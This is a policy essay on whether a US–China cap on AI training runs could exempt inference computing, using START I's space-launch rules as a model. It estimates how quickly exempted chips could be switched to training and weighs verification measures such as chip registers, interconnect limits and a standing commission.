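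Inference and training can share hardware more fully than a missile and a satellite launcher did. Dnepr needed an adapter for the satellite, and Rokot's engineers replaced everything above the second stage.

But a launch destroyed the first stage, while a chip used to answer questions can still train models just as well as before. The stock of chips is also growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

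Twenty missiles at START I's launch sites could never have carried more than 200 warheads, however long they stood there, but a small group of exempt chips can perform a large number of operations in total if its owner leaves it running. The owner needs to train a model only once, because it can then copy the parameters and run the model on all its other chips, including those it holds for inference.

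### How long the switch takes

Turning a Dnepr back into a weapon would have required reentry vehicles, but switching an inference cluster to training may require only software. The operator would stop answering requests, load a training program and the model's parameters, and set up the connections through which the chips exchange results.

In published measurements, these steps take seconds to minutes. *DynaTrain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that loading a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 30 seconds and that starting the training software on 32 chips takes nearly 30 more. Redividing the saved model among a different number of chips before loading it adds about two minutes. *LiveR* (2026) reports nearly 60 seconds for starting and warming up 32 chips with a smaller model, and minutes for the whole stop and restart.

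Engineers are working to shorten even this, because idle chips are expensive. Wang and colleagues built a system that spreads a running training job over more or fewer chips without stopping it. It rearranged the 70-billion-parameter model in under two seconds and a 235-billion-parameter model in 4.36 seconds. They built it partly because customer-facing services free up many chips when demand is low, and ordinary training software can't quickly put them to use.

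*ModelLess* (2026) describes an earlier system, Lyra, that lends idle chips from inference clusters to training jobs and takes them back when customers return. The paper explains that taking chips back is harder than lending them, because a training job saves its progress regularly and can tolerate minutes of interruption, while a service for live users has to come back within seconds. A party that wanted to break out of a treaty would be moving chips from inference to training, which is the easier direction.

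Memory is a more serious obstacle. Running a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers takes about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. According to Wang and colleagues, training it also requires storing a correction for every parameter and some running averages, which brings the total to about 1,260 gigabytes before any working data, enough to fill sixteen H100s. A cluster that serves many copies of a model on pairs of chips would therefore have to join the pairs into larger groups with fast links. Big inference clusters increasingly have such links already, because the largest models no longer fit on one server.

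These measurements come mostly from small jobs, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips. Setting up a run that large for the first time could take weeks of testing. But most of that work is programming, and engineers could do much of it in advance on smaller runs that an agreement allowed.

### The data centre and the launch site

START I could keep space launch sites separate from the missile force because each party needed very few of them. Data centres are numerous, and the same building can both serve customers and train models, as DeepSeek's nightly switch between the two shows.

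A single data centre could also undermine a cap far more than a single launch site could. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could already complete more than 20 training runs a month the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Under START I, a launch site could fire no more missiles at one time than it had launchers.

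A contract can change who uses a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. The deal didn't require moving any chips. If an exemption depended on who used a site or for what, a deal like this could end it almost immediately.

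Distance gave START I some protection, since a spare missile 100 kilometres from the nearest silo could not be loaded into it quickly. Chips, however, can work together without being moved. In *What networking platform treats regional GPU capacity as one logical training cluster?*, Nvidia claims that its networking equipment lets separate data centres operate as one. The page is an advertisement, but developers have an obvious reason to want this capability.

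Some inference sites look much harder to convert to training. The head of Megaport, a company that sells network connections, argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise IT infrastructure isn't built for AI inference* that inference needs many smaller sites near its users, linked by ordinary Ethernet, while training needs huge clusters in one room with special links. This probably describes a company's own servers well, but it doesn't describe DeepSeek or any other developer that moves chips between inference and training every day.

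### The training run and the reentry vehicle

START I could define a reentry vehicle as a physical object, but a training run is a computation performed on chips. The only output an inspector could look for is a file of parameters, which resembles any other large file.

Ordinary training does have a recognisable pattern. Many copies of the model work on different pieces of data, and after each step they exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculated for the parameters. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other.

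Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after initial training, blurs this pattern. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary inference. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually run the rollouts on inference software and the adjustments on training software, and would like to move chips from one to the other as the rollouts finish. *ModelLess* lists rollouts among the jobs that can run on a customer-facing service's idle chips.

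A server that produces rollouts for a banned model may look much like one that answers customers. START I had a mild form of this problem because a capsule returning an experiment from orbit could resemble a reentry vehicle on radar. But capsules were rare, whereas rollouts may account for most of the operations in a reinforcement-learning run. An agreement that capped training would have to specify whether those operations count toward the cap.

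### How much computing power goes to inference?

START I's launch sites could have added at most about 1.25 percent to a party's delivery vehicles. Estimates for inference measure different things. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays figures from the consultancy Deloitte on all AI computing power and from the research firm Gartner on cloud spending. Futurum, another research firm, also tracks spending. ITPro's *Why networking is just as important as compute in AI data centers* cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts on data-centre expenses. For individual developers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI's computing power, and Epoch AI has broken down Anthropic's spending.

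| Estimate | What it measures | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, in Banyan Hill | All AI computing power | A third in 2023, half in 2025, two-thirds expected in 2026 |
| Gartner, in Banyan Hill | Spending on AI cloud infrastructure, 2026 forecast | 55% |
| Futurum | Spending on infrastructure for AI platforms | 26% in 2022, 59% in figures of April 2026, 72% forecast for 2030 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ITPro | Data-centre expenses, undated | At most 40%, since training takes about 60% |
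| Epoch AI | OpenAI's computing power in 2025 | About half |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 | About 40% |

Deloitte's two-thirds figure is the one people repeat most, but it is a forecast for 2026. It also suits companies with something to sell, such as Positron AI, which makes inference servers and uses the same share in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026). The Epoch estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic seem more solid because they rest on company disclosures or press reports of the companies' accounts.

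Excluding 2022 and 2023, the lowest figures in the table are around 40 percent, about thirty times the margin that START I allowed at its launch sites. An exemption for all inference would probably cover about half of the chips the agreement was meant to control.

Not all of the remaining half goes to frontier training either. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to inference or the final training runs for its models. Other chips do work that has little to do with the most capable models. By Epoch's median estimates, the five largest frontier developers together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million then in operation. An agreement that regulated only those five would have left more than half of the world's AI computing power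 unregulated.

Meta is a useful case because its largest exempt use would be recommender systems, which the American export rule of November 2026 already spares. In mid-2025, outside estimates split Meta's AI chips about equally between frontier AI and recommenders. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of that year, so recommenders may have used around a million of them. Late in 2025 the company began to prioritize frontier AI, and Epoch thinks it plausible that the balance has since shifted a good deal.

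### How long would a breakout take?

If a fleet has $N$ chips, each performing $r$ useful operations a second, and a party diverts a share $f$ of them to a run of $C$ operations, the run takes

$$t = \frac{C}{f\,N\,r}$$

Take an invented fleet of 100,000 chips that each manage $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and a run of $10^{26}$ operations. The whole fleet needs

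$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 29\text{ days}$$

If half the fleet is exempt as inference capacity, that half alone would take 58 days. If only 1.25 percent is exempt, as with START I's launchers, those 1,250 chips would take about 6.3 years.

Newer chips are faster, but frontier runs have also grown. The largest known run as of September 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100s, based on its theoretical 8-bit performance. Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

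| Fleet | Run, in operations | Whole fleet | Exempt half | Exempt 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at $4\times10^{14}$ a second | $10^{26}$ | 29 days | 58 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 GB200s | $5\times10^{26}$ | 57 days | 114 days | 12.5 years |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | $5\times10^{26}$ | 8 days | 17 days | 1.8 years |

All three rows assume $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second for each H100-equivalent. They also assume that fast links let the diverted chips work on a single run, that the data and programs are ready, and that nothing breaks down. The last row is the most optimistic for the party breaking out, because OpenAI's chips are spread across many sites and few developers have tried to train one model across so many. Across Epoch's range for the fleet, the exempt half would take 13 to 23 days to finish the run.

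On the other hand, the table assumes a modest speed. The MIRI draft's calculations use about $10^{15}$ operations a second for an H100, which would cut every time in the table by 60 percent. OpenAI's exempt half would then need less than a week.

The time needed to carry out a training run secretly may not change much as the industry grows. Epoch estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold to fivefold a year, and OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If both trends continue, the largest runs and the fleets that could secretly carry them out will grow at roughly the same rate.

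A small exemption matters more under a lower cap. The MIRI draft would ban training at $10^{24}$ operations, and 1.25 percent of OpenAI's fleet, or about 22,000 H100-equivalents, would reach that total in 1.3 days. START I's small percentage was safe because a party needed hundreds of extra warheads to change the balance. A single run can defeat a training cap, so the size of an exemption has to be judged against the computing power that run needs.

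Users might notice a breakout. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and a service that lost half its chips would slow down or turn customers away. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so there may be little spare capacity to divert. But companies also ration their services for ordinary reasons, as Anthropic did when it capped use during peak hours. A party could also divert chips only at night. If the exempt half of the invented fleet trained for eight hours a day, the run would take 174 days, and most customers would see no difference.

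A developer doesn't control all the chips that run its models. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch notes that the developer may be unable to reassign those chips. This would be a real obstacle for a company acting alone, but a government that controlled the cloud companies could probably get around it.

### Could slow links or special chips keep inference separate?

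The table assumes that no physical barrier prevents the switch. Several researchers think one could, mainly because large-scale training needs much faster links than inference does.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside, perhaps one megabit a second instead of the usual 400 gigabits. The aim is to make large training runs about 100 times slower while inference continues. Pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough, because a large training run uses thousands of chips, while a copy of a model that serves customers can fit inside one pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same idea and a looser version, an adjustable cap on how many chips can be linked.

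With such limits, the exempt half of the hypothetical fleet would need about 16 years instead of 58 days. Under START I, stored missiles added little because silos were scarce, and a scarcity of fast links would have a similar effect here. But a network switch is much easier to hide or install than a silo.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on real hardware. They measured the traffic between two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training generated 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, text inference generated about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked near 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of one megabyte a second. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, supervised the project.

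They then tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps and occasionally exchanges results. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

A monitor that raises an alarm and a hard limit on speed give different protection here. At one megabyte a second, 100 gigabytes takes only about 28 hours to send, so a hard limit would have delayed this small run by little more than a day. The limit works much better against large models. One exchange for a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's R1, involves about 1.34 terabytes each way, which takes

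$$\frac{1.34\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{6}\text{ bytes per second}} \approx 1.3\times10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 16\text{ days}$$

If each step takes ten seconds, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so the run would spend nearly all its time waiting and be about 270 times slower. Compressing the results or exchanging them less often would reduce the delay but would usually make the model somewhat worse.

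Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* makes a similar case for limiting traffic in existing data centres. It estimates that these limits would make training a model much larger than today's frontier models so inefficient that even a state might be deterred. Because the estimate is for larger models, it is less reassuring about a cap below the current frontier, like MIRI's.

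Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge their test's weaknesses. It used four chips, far fewer than a production cluster, and the monitor ran on the owner's machines, where the owner could easily falsify its readings. A real agreement would need equipment that the other side could trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until then, the slow links are mostly a proposal.

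Chips that can do only inference would be a stronger barrier. Nvidia now offers a separate inference rack, the LPX, alongside its training rack, according to Rack2Cloud's *The Training/Inference Split Is Now Hardware*. Positron's servers use ordinary memory instead of the fast memory in most AI chips, and the company claims that modular data centres can be running them within 90 to 120 days. Hardware in general also seems to be becoming better suited to inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

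But such chips are a small part of the present stock. Stanford HAI attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, whose main AI chips handle both jobs. The argument from special chips therefore mostly concerns what governments could require in future.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for both barriers, because rollouts could still run over slow links and on inference-only chips. Suppose rollouts made up nine-tenths (an invented share) of a run of $10^{26}$ operations. The exempt half of the 100,000 chips could produce them in 52 days. The remaining $10^{25}$ operations would need fast links, but 5,000 chips could perform them in 58 days. MIRI estimates that intelligence services would probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips and might miss one with 1,000, so a hidden site with 5,000 is a realistic worry.

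Network limits might still interfere with reinforcement learning. The chips that produce rollouts need fresh parameters each time the model improves, and at one megabyte a second a model the size of R1 would take about 16 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for occasional large transfers, because ordinary inference also has to load its models. A monitor could then count these transfers and treat frequent loading as a warning sign. But a developer could keep each update small by training only a small fraction of the parameters, a method called LoRA. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning and LoRA for later work, and nobody appears to have published a test of network limits against either.

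## What limits could an exemption for civilian computing power carry?

If the United States and China banned training runs above $10^{26}$ operations but left AI chips free for other work, negotiators could try to apply to chips each condition that START I placed on missiles that became space launchers. The conditions on the hardware itself carry over fairly well, but those that relied on watching what a party did with the hardware carry over badly, because an operator can switch a chip to a different job without physically touching it.

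### Keeping exempt chips on a register

START I covered an ICBM from the time it first left its factory, under Article III(6) of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (annotated text at FAS). The equivalent rule for AI would register every chip above a set performance when it left the factory and keep it on the register until officials had confirmed its destruction. A chip used to serve customers would be exempt from the limits on training hardware but would stay on the register.

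A register would make it harder to move chips secretly to an undeclared site, but it would show only a chip's location, not what it was computing. It would also start out incomplete, because factories have already sold millions of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new production would not be enough, since the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The world's stock is equivalent to about 17 million H100s, so even a register that was 99 percent complete would miss about 171,000. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 17 days if somebody managed to gather and link them.

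Plan A, the recommendation at the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, includes such a register. In this scenario, which the American nonprofit published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten defending the plan, guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. The essay compares the rules with American controls on addictive medicines. A month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs only about $14, but doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. A small laboratory would probably notice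 the paperwork more than the price. Households would notice very little, since home computers don't contain such chips.

### Capping the number

START I allowed 20 launchers at space launch sites. To work out a similar cap for chips, suppose each government wanted a year's warning of a breakout that used only exempt chips. The number of H100s it could let the other side exempt is

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3.15\times10^{7}} \approx 7{,}900$$

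where the second figure in the denominator is the number of seconds in a year. That is less than 0.05 percent of the world's stock. A cap this low would stop the breakout, but it would also shut down most of the AI services that the exemption was meant to protect.

A cap could still work for a narrower category, and Plan A reportedly has one for private use. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would let AI companies worldwide use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve consumers with a firm promise to keep no record of what they type. Companies could use up to 100 million with a looser promise, and up to 100 billion with no such promise. The critic objects that the private tier has room only for comparatively weak models.

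Governments could also limit how fast the exempt stock grows. This might matter because installed chips, including those that serve customers, keep multiplying during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model of a pause by two rival countries, in which the later a country secretly resumed development, the less time it would need to reach the frontier. In its example, computing power doubles every six months, and the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement needs at least 6.89 months of warning to hold, so it stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. Plan A's pause would last five years. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and only illustrate the mechanism, but the direction seems right. Slower growth would mean fewer new services and higher prices for ordinary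 users.

Any such cap would need a procedure for changing it. According to a note in the University of Oslo's copy of the treaty, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991), the START parties raised their limit on silos and mobile launchers at launch sites from 10 to 12 in July 2001.

### Declared sites and a forbidden act

An agreement could limit the exemption to declared data centres, with an exception for very small holdings. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none left, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as ready for immediate use. The chips could also report their own location, but Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

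Declared sites would expose an operator who moved chips to a secret building, but not one who left them in place and switched to prohibited programs. For the same reason, START I's 100-kilometre rule has no useful counterpart. A university or hospital with its own servers would have to accept inspections or rent computing elsewhere, which is awkward when the data are patients' records.

Large computing sites are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. But the difficulty of getting that much power in one place may push companies to spread one training run over many sites, each of which would be easier to miss. A party that suspected a hidden site would want to inspect it at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its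 members the right to request such inspections, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no member has ever used it.

START I also forbade flying missiles with reentry vehicles from launch sites, and a breach would have been visible. The closest AI rule would forbid an exempt site to train a model on more than, say, 1,000 linked chips, but nobody outside the building could see a breach. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that treaty monitoring relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable can yet show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

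That criticism is fair for rules about what a model can do, but weaker for a rule about traffic between chips, which instruments can measure. The exemption could instead forbid sustained heavy traffic out of any small group of exempt chips. This would stop ordinary large-scale training but might not stop attempts to train with reinforcement learning. It would also catch non-AI work such as weather forecasts and other large simulations, which need fast links among thousands of processors. The centres that run them would need a separate permit.

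### Notice and technical data

The rule could require operators to give at least 24 hours' notice before starting any job above $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable, publicly announced models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Unpublished experiments would add to these counts, but the load would still be light enough for officials to read every report.

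Notice of a missile launch was hard to falsify because the other side could see the rocket. An outside observer couldn't tell whether a data centre that reported nothing was hiding a job. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it happened as described, but this wouldn't reveal undeclared jobs. Advance notice would help mainly to prevent false alarms. Without it, if a company moved half its chips to a permitted experiment overnight, the other government might think it was breaking out of the agreement. Giving notice would place almost no burden on ordinary users.

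The two governments could send such notices through the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, not arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement.

Technical data declared in advance would be more useful than notice of individual computing jobs. Before an exempt cluster opened, its operator would declare the number and type of chips, the maximum power draw, and the largest group of chips with fast links between them. A data centre takes many months to build, so the deadline could be much longer than START I's ten days. The other government could then object if a site supposedly built for customer service had the network of a training site. The declaration would not cover cables added later, so inspectors would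 have to return. Operators would also have to disclose the layout of their clusters, which is valuable to competitors.

### Chips in other countries

START I allowed a party to launch from foreign soil if it kept ownership and control of the rocket. A similar rule for AI would exempt chips abroad only while a company from a member country ran the data centre, held the passwords and kept possession of the chips. This would prevent a member from giving chips to a country outside the agreement and claiming the transfer was commercial.

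The condition would miss rented computing, where launchers are a poor precedent. A customer who bought a Dnepr launch got a satellite into orbit but received no part of the missile, whereas a customer who rents chips to train a model gets the parameters, which are what the agreement is meant to prevent. The owner keeps control of the chips throughout, so the condition has to cover the customer too. The American rule of November 2026 does this for companies from restricted countries, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

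Cloud customers would have to prove who they are and, if they are companies, who owns them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government already required bank-style identity checks on chip buyers in January 2026, as part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. Most people who rent a few chips for a week would only have to fill in one more form, but customers in countries outside the agreement might lose access altogether.

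### A standing commission

The START commission settled new cases such as the Start launcher. The Leap Day deal with North Korea had no such body, and the critic of Plan A objects that the plan also lacks a way to settle new cases. In the plan's scenario, a dispute arises in 2031 over models that keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Each government could by then halt the other's chips, so the critic thinks neither would sign without knowing how they would settle such a dispute. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated this and would welcome a better procedure, and that open research and mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present.

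A commission for exempt chips could rule on new hardware and training methods and adjust the limits without a formal amendment. Because AI computing capacity more than triples in a year, the commission would have to work faster than START's, which met about twice a year and took more than five years to deal with the boundary at Nenoksa. It could also deadlock, since it would have only two main members.

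A default rule would reduce the damage from a deadlock. Article III(4)(b) of START I had one for missiles with a front section of fundamentally new design. The parties had to agree whether a special formula for counting warheads applied to such a missile, and until they did, it was counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in tests. That default was fairly mild. A stricter one seems better for AI, under which any disputed chip or method counts as training until the commission decides. Honest companies would sometimes have to delay a product launch, but an owner would gain nothing by stalling.

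### Rules that work whatever the software does

The register, the technical data and the commission would still work if an operator changed the program running on exempt chips. The limits on declared sites, the forbidden act, notice and control abroad need to be supplemented, because each can leave an operator free to start training on those chips. Four rules could fill this gap. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

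| Rule | Example | What it would stop | What it would leave open | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | At most 100 exempt chips with fast links between them | Ordinary training runs on thousands of chips | Attempts for reinforcement learning | Operators of very large models, scientific computing |
| Links between clusters | One megabyte a second out of each group | Joining small groups into a large one | Training methods that exchange little data | Anyone who moves large files often |
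| Licensed operators | A licence to rent out more than 1,000 chips | Anonymous owners and tenants | A government that orders its own licensees to cheat | Small cloud companies |
| Reports of large jobs | A report on any job above $10^{25}$ operations | Large runs by companies that obey the law | Jobs split into parts, and secret jobs | Developers |

The limits on size and links matter most because they change how fast the chips can train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers exempting chips from monitoring by their number and type, and warns that progress in distributed training could make small clusters useful in combination. That progress has been limited so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised run had reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Taking Grok 4 as the frontier model, that is about $5\times10^{23}$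 operations, which is 1/200 of a cap of $10^{26}$ but half of MIRI's cap of $10^{24}$.

A rule about chip design could help too. START I treated a new type of long-range cruise missile without a nuclear warhead as nuclear unless inspectors could tell it apart from the nuclear ones. The AI equivalent would count any chip or server as training hardware unless its maker could show a physical difference. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that the researcher Hickey drew a similar lesson in 2024 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, arguing that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish before anybody tries to verify a treaty. Such a rule would benefit makers of inference-only chips but not owners of ordinary chips.

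### Is civilian use too large to cap?

The calculation for a year's warning suggests that the total is too large. An exemption could instead limit how many chips can work together and let the total grow. A billion people could keep using AI services that run on small groups of chips, provided the links between the groups stayed slow. Models too big for one group could not run this way, so the permitted group size would have to grow with the models.

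Home computers and phones raise the same question on a larger scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly use that many. Plan A would leave consumer devices alone until their production was on course to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. It would then ration them through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. MIRI is more worried about these devices because training methods keep improving.

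### Do declared sites expose trade secrets?

Verification can expose some secrets, and Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so the harm from exposing secrets would be additional. In Gan's example, halving those resources lets the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling them rules it out from the start.

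Inspectors could limit the harm from disclosure by measuring little. Counting chips, reading power meters and recording traffic volume reveal much less than rerunning a company's jobs, which requires its programs and data. START I made a comparable allowance by exempting satellites in orbit from its telemetry rules.

The critic of Plan A worries more about customers than about companies. Under the plan, governments could tap the optical cables in data centres and read the unencrypted text of nearly everything people ask an AI. The same governments would have to uphold any promise to keep no records, and the critic expects them to drop it. The plan's writer answered that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private. Keeping more use private seems the better design for an exemption, since the monitoring is meant to detect training, and the text of people's questions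 is of little use for that.

### Would the exemption favour the companies already on top?

American launch companies made a similar complaint about surplus missiles, whose low cost they feared. Governments dealt with that complaint mostly outside the arms treaties. Burnett and Lihani (1996) describe trade agreements in which the United States set quotas on commercial satellite launches by China, Russia and Ukraine, and required prices on a par with Western ones. Under the policy of the time, these agreements were expected to lapse in 2001. On 28 September 1995, the same day the START parties initialled Joint Statement 21, the White House sent a separate memorandum, *U.S. Policy on the Use of Foreign Excess Strategic Ballistic Missiles* (1995), to the trade representative and the commerce secretary as well as the arms-control agency.

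With chips, the danger is the opposite, because limits could favour the companies already ahead. Large cloud companies can afford licences, guards and lawyers, and a cap on training would also preserve the lead of whoever already had the best model. Negotiators could reduce the burden on small firms by basing the exemption on hardware, so that a firm with 16 chips needs no licence, and by giving the licensing rules an end date, as the launch quotas had. Preventing a cap from preserving the leader's advantage is harder. Plan A would have developers publish their research methods, and predicts that this would produce about ten companies by 2035 with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten, though friendly to the plan, points out that a government could adopt the plan's restrictions without the sharing.

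### Would a narrow exemption cost the agreement its signatories?

The United States looks harder to bring into a deal than China at the moment, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. China's interest is disputed. The critic of Plan A doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal, because it is only about eight months behind in AI models and is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, however, claims that China strongly wants AI arms control, partly because it is behind.

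A generous exemption would make countries more willing to sign but would give less warning of a breakout. Allowing many chips while strictly limiting the links between them would ease this conflict, because most civilian users would not notice the limits. Governments could also offer something in return for joining. Plan A, for example, would give middle-sized countries a share of computing power. That offer may mean less to China, which according to Bessent has ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence and is building its own.

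### Writers for and against the comparison with arms control

Few writers who apply arms control to AI start from START I's rules on space launches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons the strongest precedents, because they combine binding duties with inspections. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, explores similar institutions built on control of computing power. The nuclear and chemical treaties may suit chips better than START I, because they cover material that stays in civilian use, under inspection, for years, whereas a space launcher flew only once.

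The argument for comparing AI with nuclear arms control is mostly about hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, which inspectors can detect more easily than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Baker's view that, with preparation, verification would become no harder than the problems nuclear arms control managed. It adds that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI leaves much less time. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) applies arms control methods to AI and stresses that a few laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

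The opponents have different reasons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the nuclear model raises false hopes of controlling its spread and distracts from its economic benefits. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) rejects any AI arms control agreement. NIPP expects China to sign and cheat while American companies obey the law, and it cites Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as precedents.

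The general-purpose argument is the reason to have an exemption at all, so it bears more on how wide to make the exemption than on whether to cap training. NIPP's argument is a serious objection to relying on licences and reports, which depend on each government policing its own companies. It has less force against limits that the other side can check for itself, which START I largely relied on.

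Checking that something is absent remains the hard part. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the failed talks of 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could similarly exempt the clusters that nobody can reliably find. The drawback of the 1963 treaty was that both sides went on developing nuclear weapons underground for almost thirty years.
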